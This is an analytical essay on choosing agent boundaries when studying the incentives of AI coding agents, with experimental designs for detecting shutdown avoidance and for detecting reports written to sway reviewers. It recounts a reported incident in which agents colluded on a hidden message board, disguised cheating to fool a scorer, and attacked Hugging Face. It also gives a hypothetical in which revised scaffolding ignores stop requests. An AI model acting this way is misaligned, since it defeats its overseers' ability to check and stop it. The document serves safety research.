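An experimenter can test the first claim by changing how reviewers react, letting the developers retrain, and comparing the reports. To test the second, she should freeze the weights and change only what the model knows about its reviewers. Three versions of the prompt would be informative:

| What the prompt explains, truthfully | A model with a learned style | A model that aims to influence reviewers to get approval |
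| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers read the report and then decide | Smooth reports | Smooth reports |
| Reviewers run the code and never see the report | Smooth reports | Less reason to write smoothly |
| Reviewers read the report, but a coin toss decides approval | Smooth reports | Less reason to write smoothly |

The report can't influence the reviewer in the second version, and in the third it can but there is no longer anything to gain from doing so. A model that stopped trying to impress reviewers in the second version but kept trying in the third would seem to value their good opinion for its own sake. This applies the test for telling ends from means to a reviewer's opinion instead of a mouse's position.

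The results could still mislead, because a model writing only to be useful also adapts to its readers and might write a different report for a machine log than for a person. To separate usefulness from influence, the experimenter needs cases where they conflict. For example, she could mention in the prompt that reviewers approve any report whose last line claims that all the tests passed. A model writing only to inform its reader wouldn't include that line when it was false. As with the settings file, the prompt should describe the facts and leave the model to work out what to write.

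Finding no change is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have used the information. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) argues that something counts as an incentive only if the agent's policy takes it into account when choosing actions. In 240 runs with two models on 60 tasks, wording the prompt in terms of incentives had no detectable effect on success. Varying the models' computing resources by task raised success on the hardest kind from 60% to 100%, but this may have made the models more capable without giving them a new motive. An experimenter studying reviewers should first check that the model understands and uses simpler facts about them.

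### A loop that revises itself

In the coding-agent example, people decide when to retrain the model and when to change the prompt. Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, describe a system that makes these revisions itself. It needs a description of the task and a verifier, a program that scores the results. It has three parts built from language models:

- The *Meta-Agent* writes the first scaffold.
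- The *task-specific agent* does the work. It consists of the scaffold and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.
- The *Feedback-Agent* reads the full record of each attempt, including every prompt, tool call and score, and then either rewrites the scaffold or trains the model's weights. If it chooses training, it also chooses the training method.

The Meta-Agent and the Feedback-Agent both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights stayed fixed. Training adjusted a small set of weights added to gpt-oss-120b. Hebbar and colleagues tested the system on classifying Chinese criminal cases into 191 charges, speeding up a program used in protein structure prediction, and cleaning up noisy gene-expression data. Higher scores are better on all three tasks.

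| Task | First scaffold | Best earlier result | Scaffold revisions only | Scaffold and weight revisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal charges | 13.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Program speed | 0.105 | 1.292 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Gene-expression data | 0.048 | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The scaffold revisions added things like output parsers, retry rules and, for the criminal cases, a conventional text classifier. The weight revisions changed what the model proposed. On the gene-expression task, the first retrained version rounded the estimated counts to non-negative whole numbers, a simple step that no scaffold revision had included.

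These results show that revising both parts can beat revising the scaffold alone, but they don't isolate the effect of training. The system trained the weights only after progress from revising the scaffold had stalled, so the combined version also had more attempts. The table also has no version that revised only the weights. For the criminal charges task, Hebbar and colleagues write that training ran the model's scripts on the test split, which they also used to measure accuracy. If so, the 70.1% may partly reflect training on the test data.

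An analyst who draws the boundary around the model and its scaffold leaves out the Feedback-Agent, the part of SIA that decides how both will change. It is less clear whether the Feedback-Agent is itself a decision-maker. On all three tasks, it switched from revising the scaffold to revising the weights when scores stopped improving. It could have been adapting to what each kind of revision achieves, or it could have a habit of first trying the option that takes fewer resources. An experimenter could test this by making training useless on some tasks, giving the Feedback-Agent time to find out, and checking whether it goes back to revising the scaffold.

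SIA involves no reviewers, and its verifier never changes in response to the agent, so the verifier meets the condition for trusting the path criterion. Hebbar and colleagues still expect trouble because the scaffold and the weights are both revised to raise the same score. The scaffold adapts to the current weights, and the weights then adapt to a scaffold that will soon change. The two can settle into a combination that scores well on the verifier but fails when either part changes. Hebbar and colleagues present this as a limitation and didn't test for it. If developers replaced the verifier with a grader fitted to approvals, both the scaffold and the weights could adapt to whatever sways reviewers, and a reviewer who checked only the weights would miss how the scaffold had adapted.

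### When the overseer learns too

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) draws the boundary elsewhere. A pretrained agent with a fixed policy proposes an action at every step. A small control layer around the agent has two players, both of whom learn. The AI player either plays, letting the proposed action go ahead, or asks for review. The human player simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

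| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI plays | Proposed action goes ahead | Proposed action goes ahead |
| AI asks | Proposed action goes ahead | Human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

When the AI player chooses to play, the human can't override it. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what would lead an agent to submit to review when nobody can force it to.

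Their main theorem is about a switch from asking to playing in a single state, while the human's policy stays the same. It says that if the switch doesn't make the AI player worse off, it can't make the human worse off either. This requires two assumptions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that the values to the two players can be written as

$$V^{\text{AI}} = \Phi(\pi_{\text{AI}}, \pi_{\text{H}}) + U^{\text{AI}}(\pi_{\text{H}}), \qquad V^{\text{H}} = \Phi(\pi_{\text{AI}}, \pi_{\text{H}}) + U^{\text{H}}(\pi_{\text{AI}}).$$

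Both values share the term $\Phi$, and each player's other term depends only on the other player's policy. The *ask-burden assumption* is that the human's separate term $U^{\text{H}}$ doesn't fall when the AI player switches from asking to playing.

Suppose the switch raises the AI player's value by 3. The human's policy hasn't changed, so $U^{\text{AI}}$ hasn't either, and the whole gain comes from $\Phi$. The human therefore gains 3 as well, plus any change in $U^{\text{H}}$, which isn't negative under the second assumption. Without that assumption, the human could lose. If a reviewer learned about the codebase from the questions, and losing them lowered $U^{\text{H}}$ by 5, the switch would lower her value by 2.

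In their main experiments, Overman and Bayati satisfy both assumptions in the simplest way, by giving the two players the same reward. The theorem then follows almost immediately, as they acknowledge, because whatever helps one player helps the other. The difficult part is choosing a reward that reflects what the human wants. Their reward penalises questions, reviews and unsafe actions, so someone must first specify which actions are unsafe. If the shared reward were a reviewer's approval, the theorem's guarantee would apply to approval, including approval won by smooth reports.

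They also prove a weaker result for players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's private reward is at most $\kappa$ per step, and a reward one step later counts for $\gamma$ times as much, the human loses at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. In their grid experiment, the penalty for asking one question was 0.1. With $\kappa$ set to that value and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 40. The penalty for stepping into lava was 50, so the guarantee would still allow a loss 80% as large.

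In the grid experiment, the fixed agent had learned a route before the experimenters put lava on it. The two players learned to ask and oversee near the lava, and the violations stopped. In a second experiment, both players were versions of Qwen3 30B with separately trained additions to their weights. Their tasks included giving guests access to a smart lock when the user hadn't clearly identified the guests. The AI player asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. The "human" player oversaw 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones.

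This is good evidence that two models can learn to coordinate when they share a reward. It says much less about people, who get tired or come to trust a system too much, which is one of the problems the game was designed to address. The fixed agent is also a strong assumption for a deployment in which the developers keep retraining. Once retraining changes what the agent proposes, the two players face a different game from the one they learned. (An analyst who applied Algorithm 2 to the version with a shared reward would also get one agent where there should be two, the same error as in the assistance game.)

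### A message board for isolated agents

So far the loop has contained one running agent at a time, but developers often run many copies at once. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit flaws in software. Mistakes in the benchmark made some agents' tasks impossible, and many of those agents looked for ways to cheat.

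The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents mostly aimed to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and stealing answers seemed to be a lesser aim.

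An analyst who had drawn the boundary around one run would not have expected other agents in the diagram. Once the board existed, each agent's messages could affect what hundreds of others did, and their discoveries could affect its own score. With these links in the diagram, each agent could have an incentive to influence the others. The board also gave each agent more options. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, so a safety test of a single copy would have underestimated what the copies could do together.

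### One decision-maker or many?

Some of the agents' behavior looks like the work of a single decision-maker. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of them on. Nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents developed shared signals for pausing or vetoing an action. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for what they called the "collective". More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack quickly joined in.

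That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten thermostats in a cold building all switch on together, and nobody would call them one thermostat. Agents built on the same model, with similar tasks and the same messages in front of them, may respond alike because they have similar decision rules. (They didn't all share weights, since the group included agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased OpenAI model.)

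Other evidence suggests that there were many decision-makers. The agents duplicated one another's work and sometimes came into conflict. Some acted as recruiters and put considerable pressure on others to take risks, which a single decision-maker wouldn't have needed to do. A passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* describes an agent that decided the activity was malicious and refused to take part.

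Under the method in *Discovering Agents*, whether to treat several agents as one depends on whether the same utility shaped their decisions. How strongly the agents' sacrifices support a shared utility depends largely on what they had to lose. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of passing its own task. Volunteering for an experiment would end that chance but raise each of 200 other agents' chances of passing their own tasks by one percentage point. An agent that cares only about its own score would lose 0.10 expected passes by volunteering, while one that cares about the total number of passes would gain 2 − 0.10 = 1.90.

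If an agent has no chance left, though, it loses nothing by volunteering under either utility. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and one reminded its target that the target had already spoiled its own attempt and so had no score to lose. The agents that took the risks may therefore have been the ones with least to lose. From its argument, that recruiter also seems to have expected other agents to care about their own scores.

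Another explanation is that a model trained to be helpful might treat a message from another agent much as it treats a request from a user. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought the research would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". The board would then be a source of instructions, and the agents could cooperate without a common goal.

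An experimenter could compare these explanations in a closed simulation with harmless tasks. She could give some agents a good chance of passing their own task and ask them to sacrifice that chance for the others. In a second condition, she could make the same request but explain that the other agents' tasks had been cancelled. If the agents refused only in the second condition, they were probably acting to help the group succeed. If they agreed in both, they were probably just doing what they were asked.

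On present evidence, it seems best to treat the agents as many decision-makers with similar goals, connected by a shared memory. The messages gave them a way to coordinate, but sharing information doesn't by itself mean they share a utility. When Reid and colleagues write that agents "collude", they mean only that the behaviour fits that pattern, without implying any human-like intent.

### Did training select for it?

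The distinction between selection and aiming applies to this incident too. The agents had come to believe from the benchmark's paper that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers, so they put great effort into making cheating look legitimate. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI hadn't implemented this check. It is hard to explain the agents' response to this belief as a fixed habit triggered by the task, which suggests that they were aiming at the score during the run.

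That doesn't show where the aim came from. Earlier rounds of training may have rewarded agents for getting past such checks, but incidents during training were outside the investigation's scope. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), METR has since called for broader inquiries into whether different copies colluded and whether investigators can trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs that reinforced it. The first question is about the boundary between copies, and the second is about whether the boundary should include training.

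The evidence has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse them. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had successfully disguised what it was doing, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, and at least one reader on LessWrong thought its terms were far too restrictive. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they mention in the text.

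## Is there one correct boundary, and how should an analyst choose it?

A coding agent probably doesn't have one correct agent boundary. Which part counts as the decision-maker depends on which variables the analyst includes, and several choices can describe the same system accurately. But some boundaries are wrong because they lead to false predictions about what happens when someone changes the system.

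### A thermometer and its blueprint

In an appendix to *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues show how the label on a variable can change while the system stays the same. A designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's reading is either correct or not:

blueprint → thermometer → correct reading

Three people model this system. The first includes all three variables. She finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if the workshop interpreted blueprints by a different convention, or if people measured temperature on a different scale. The second leaves out the blueprint, and finds that a change of scale leads to a different thermometer. The third leaves out the correct reading, and finds that the designer picks the blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer. Algorithm 2 gives them different labels:

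| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | Decision | Chance | Utility |
| Thermometer and correct reading | Left out | Decision | Utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer | Decision | Utility | Left out |

If a model leaves out a utility, the variables that directly affect it become utilities. If it leaves out a decision, the variables that the decision directly affects become decisions.

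A change of scale affects the thermometer's mechanism in the second model but not in the first. The two models are still consistent, because "mechanism" means something different in each. In the first, it is the way the workshop turns a blueprint into a thermometer, which doesn't depend on the scale. In the second, it is which thermometers the workshop produces.

Leaving a variable out of the model could also make a coding agent look as if it wanted to survive. Suppose the agent's actions affect whether its run continues, which affects whether a bug gets fixed. An analyst who records only the actions and whether the run continues will label continuing as the utility, and may conclude that the agent values its own survival. If she also records whether the bug gets fixed, continuing becomes a means of fixing it.

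### Four ways that agency depends on a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice of variables is only one of several choices behind any claim about agency. The paper starts from a philosophical account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. It argues that checking any of these properties first requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. It calls these choices together a reference frame.

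Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick could be part of what perceives and acts, or another object in the world. They anticipate the objection that the choice of boundary only determines which system we are asking about, and reply that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

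A bird seems to be the source of its movement when it flaps its wings, but a wall doesn't when a wrecking ball knocks it down. To draw this distinction in general, we need a causal model, and the answer then depends on the model's variables, as it did for the thermometer.

Goals are harder to pin down, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that goal. A goal that gives every outcome zero reward fits every behaviour, since all behaviours do equally well. Abel and colleagues conclude that we need a further principle to tell meaningful goals from meaningless ones.

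This argument is much stronger for an observer than for an experimenter, as the research they cite on inferring rewards suggests. A mouse with nothing to gain has no reason to turn when the cheese moves, so if it turns every time, zero reward is a poor explanation. (Strictly, zero reward is still consistent with the turning, unless the analyst also assumes that agents don't change their behaviour without a reason, as Kenton and colleagues do.)

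Adaptation depends on which changes in behaviour count, as it did for the frozen model that read about a new settings file.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to future work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. The system doesn't determine the frame, but some frames are more useful than others for a given purpose. Abel and colleagues mention usefulness as a possible principle for choosing, but leave open which principles are defensible.

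### What moves with the boundary

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, separates the facts about a learning program that depend on the boundary from those that don't. His main example is a program that learns to play a video game. The game produces detailed images, some code shrinks them, and a neural network uses the smaller images to estimate the value of each action. An analyst could count the shrinking code as part of the game or part of the player.

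The program runs the same way wherever the analyst draws the boundary. But the *optimal* value of an action, which is the expected total reward if the player acts as well as possible from then on, depends on what the player can see. If the shrinking code is part of the player, the best possible player could use details that the small screens leave out.

| Changes with the boundary | Stays the same |
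| --- | --- |
| The optimal value of an action | The behaviour of many learning algorithms |
| The optimal policy and its expected reward | The expected reward of a fixed policy from the start of the game |
| Whether the network can represent the optimal values, which many theorems assume | The data that the program collects |

Jiang gives a small example in which a theorem's guarantee changes but the result does not. A learner faces two situations equally often and has only one action. The action earns a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, but the learner can only estimate the same reward, 0.5, for both.

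If the boundary hides the difference between the situations, the learner faces one situation with a random reward, and its estimate is exactly right. A standard theorem then guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If the learner counts as seeing two situations, its estimate is off by 0.5 in each, for an average squared error of 0.25. The theorem now guarantees only

$$0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5,$$

which is useless, because the reward is never below zero. The learner still earns 0.5 on average in both cases.

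Incentives can change in the same way. In a simplified version of another of Jiang's examples, a game ends in either a red room or a blue room. The player earns 1 point for pressing the button that matches the room. The player's earlier choices affect the probability of the red room, which is always at least one half.

A player who can't see the colour does best by pressing red, so it gains by making the red room more likely. If the player can see the colour, it always earns the point and gains nothing by steering towards either room. If some code removes the colour before the network receives the image, the boundary determines whether the optimal player has an incentive to steer towards the red room. Jiang points out that demonstrations from a player who sees the colour can be useless for training one who doesn't.

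An analyst can measure how often a coding agent's runs end when an operator asks, or the expected reward of a fixed policy, without choosing an agent boundary. The instrumental control incentive is defined in terms of optimal policies, so it can change with the boundary. An analyst should therefore report the measured behaviour alongside any claim about incentives.

Moving the boundary usually leaves behaviour unchanged, but it can affect behaviour when the boundary is part of a program's design. Some game-playing programs plan by returning to the current state many times and trying different continuations. If the program copies the computer's entire memory, it also copies the random-number generator, so chance events can turn out the same way every time. Chance events can turn out differently if it only replays the moves and screens so far. A similar question might arise for a coding agent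 that tries several fixes from a saved checkpoint, depending on whether the checkpoint includes its memory files.

### Can anyone measure a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only shows how well a modelling framework fits a system.

One of their arguments is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, a coding agent's past behaviour might fit three different goals: fixing the bug, making the tests pass, and making them pass before the user gets back.

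An experimenter can separate some of these goals by finding situations where they would lead to different actions. For example, she can give the agent an incorrect test to see whether it tries to fix the bug or pass the tests. She can't separate two goals that would lead to the same actions in every situation she can create, so the choice between them matters only if the agent later meets a situation she couldn't create.

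Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly.

The experiment seems to give analysts a reason to test what a system does, but not to conclude that there is nothing to find. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers may have been unsuited to reading weights. Anyone could presumably have told the networks apart by giving them examples from both tasks and checking which examples each network sorted correctly.

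Rajcic and Søgaard are more persuasive about systems that respond to each other. If two mice compete for a piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on how the other decides. The calculation then becomes exponentially harder as the number of possible decisions grows, and the assumptions that make it manageable also restrict which goals the analyst can consider. A coding agent and its reviewers could raise the same difficulty. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can still be useful if analysts state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

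### Agency as a social judgement

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, not a property of an individual system, and that these attributions are tied to who has to answer for an action. They compared six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research and found that only one included any element of accountability, in the form of obligations to others. They also warn that companies could escape blame by persuading the public that their models are agents.

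Their concern is reasonable, but incentive analysis is meant to predict behaviour, not assign responsibility. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's data. Knowing that the model adapts to the effects of its actions would help predict when this might happen again, but it wouldn't settle who should compensate the customer. A company can be accountable even for a simple script that never adapts. An analyst who calls the model a decision-maker should therefore make clear that this is a claim about its behaviour and doesn't remove responsibility from the people who deployed it.

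### Mechanisms that nobody can change

A commenter on the Alignment Forum post by Kenton and colleagues objected that some mechanism variables exist only in the modeller's imagination. The commenter argued that if an experimenter can't change a mechanism, and can learn about it only by watching the variable it governs, she can describe the mechanism however she likes. In that case, the commenter said, the arrow should be reversed to run from the observed variable to the modeller's belief about its mechanism.

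This is a good objection to drawing mechanisms that nobody could test, but Kenton and colleagues' method already excludes them. They assume that the experimenter has a well-specified procedure for measuring and setting every variable, including every mechanism, so the method doesn't apply to a variable that lacks one.

Many analysts can't test how a model's training would respond to a change. For example, a company that rents a model from another developer can change the prompt, the memory and the tools, but it can't retrain the model. It can still include the training process in a diagram, but it should label any arrows to and from that process as assumptions.

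### What stays fixed once the frame does

Suppose two analysts agree on the variables, how to measure and change them, and how the system will find out about each change. They should then get the same result. Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithm 1 recovers the correct mechanised causal graph, including its terminal edges, provided that the experimenter can cut every variable loose from its causes. (The proof also assumes that she knows the exact probabilities that result from each intervention, which a real experiment can only estimate.)

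Unlike the theorem about game graphs, this one doesn't assume that agents act optimally. That assumption comes in when Algorithm 2 turns the graph into decisions and utilities. The analysts should therefore agree on whether a slow-learning mouse changed direction after the cheese moved, even if they disagree about whether it counts as an agent.

Speed similarly depends on the frame of reference, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion. A passenger sitting on a train is stationary relative to the carriage and moving relative to the platform, and anyone can check both.

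A boundary can also be wrong given the variables in its own diagram. The diagram that treated only the critic as an agent was wrong in this way, because experiments on its variables would have shown that the actor adapts too. An analyst can reject that diagram without claiming that only one boundary is correct.

### A procedure for choosing

The procedure below has not been tested as a whole. Its second step is based on advice from Kenton and colleagues about choosing variables, and its other steps draw on the experiments and objections already described.

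1. *Name the harm.* Write down the outcome to avoid, and the decision that the analysis is supposed to inform.
2. *List variables that you can measure and change.* Include the ways in which the system could cause the harm and the results it might be trying to achieve. The values of each variable should cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another by definition.
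3. *State how each part could learn of a change, and how fast.* If a part has no way to find out, a test of whether it adapts will tell you nothing.
4. *Test which parts adapt.* Start with the narrowest boundary. Change what an action achieves, allow enough time for learning, and check whether the behaviour changes. Then cut off the effects of the variables involved to separate ends from means.
5. *Repeat at the next wider boundary.* Add whatever selects or revises the part you have just tested. Stop when the next part couldn't affect the harm within the period that matters. If you can't run experiments on the next part, state what you are assuming about it.
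6. *Report any conclusion that flips.* Give each conclusion with its boundary, and explain which added part made the difference.

The second step is easy to get wrong. If an analyst lists only "stops" and "refuses" as possible responses to a stop request, the list leaves out postponing. If one variable is "everything has stopped" and another is "a subagent is still working", the first rules out the second by definition, so an experimenter couldn't set them independently. It would be better to have one variable for whether the main run is active and another for each subagent.

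For the coding agent, the third step might produce this list:

| Part | How it could learn that an action has new effects | Earliest response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model during a run | The prompt and tool results | The next call |
| The model with stored memory | Notes from earlier runs | The next run |
| A program that revises the scaffold | Benchmark scores | The next revision |
| Developers and training | Logs, complaints and scored runs | The next version |

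### Would the coding agent avoid a shutdown?

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a coding agent. The harm at issue is that work continues after an operator asks the agent to stop. The variables are whether the agent tampers with the stop mechanism, whether the operator asks it to stop, whether the main run and any subagents are still active, and whether the agent fixes the bug.

To test the model during a run, the experimenter can change what a stop costs. In the first condition, a stopped run ends for good. In the second, the scaffold saves the work and resumes it the next day. The prompt explains truthfully which condition applies. The earlier invented numbers give the chance of fixing the bug:

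| Condition | Leave the stop alone | Tamper with the stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stopped run ends for good | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| A stopped run resumes later | 0.90 | 0.85 |

A model that cared only about fixing the bug would tamper with the stop in the first condition and leave it alone in the second. If the model leaves it alone in both, and further questions show that it understands the difference, the experimenter has no evidence that the model acts to avoid shutdown during a run.

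She next includes the program that revises the scaffold to raise its benchmark score, and lets it make ten revisions in each condition. Suppose the program writes a stop handler that ignores requests in the condition where stopped runs end for good, but leaves the handler alone in the condition where they resume. Her conclusion then reverses, because the model and revising program together do act to avoid shutdown, although the model hasn't changed.

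The company's developers review each revision, so the experimenter widens the boundary again to include them. If the developers reject every handler that ignores a stop request, the deployment as a whole can still be stopped, and the conclusion changes back. The company should report all three results. Preventing the program from editing the handler would fix the problem, but retraining the model wouldn't. Until then, a working stop depends on developers reading every revision carefully.

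### Would it mislead its reviewers?

For oversight, suppose the harm is that a reviewer approves a broken fix because the report leaves out what the agent didn't test. The variables are whether the fix passes a set of hidden tests, whether the report lists the untested parts, and whether the reviewer approves. As in the earlier example, reviewers approve 60% of reports that list the untested parts and 80% of smooth reports that omit them.

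Suppose the reports stay the same in the earlier prompt test, which varies the information the model gets about how reviewers decide. The experimenter then adds a memory that stores each report with the reviewer's decision. Some copies of the agent work with reviewers who only read the report, and others with reviewers who run the code first.

The size of the memory now matters. If it holds ten reports of each style from reviewers who only read them, there is a 22% chance that the candid reports have at least as many approvals as the smooth ones. With a hundred of each, the chance is about 0.1%. An agent with the smaller memory might therefore stay candid only because it has too little evidence that smooth reports do better, so finding no change would be much more informative with the larger memory.

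The next wider boundary includes training. Suppose the developers train a separate version of the model on each reviewer group's approvals, and only the version trained on report readers' approvals writes smooth reports more often. The training process then responds to how easily reports sway reviewers, although neither test of the frozen model found any response.

Which result matters more depends on what the company is deciding. If it plans to use the current version for a week without retraining, the most relevant evidence is the tests of the frozen model and how often its reports already leave out gaps. If it is deciding whether to train the next version on approvals, the result for the wider boundary is a good reason to have reviewers run the code first.
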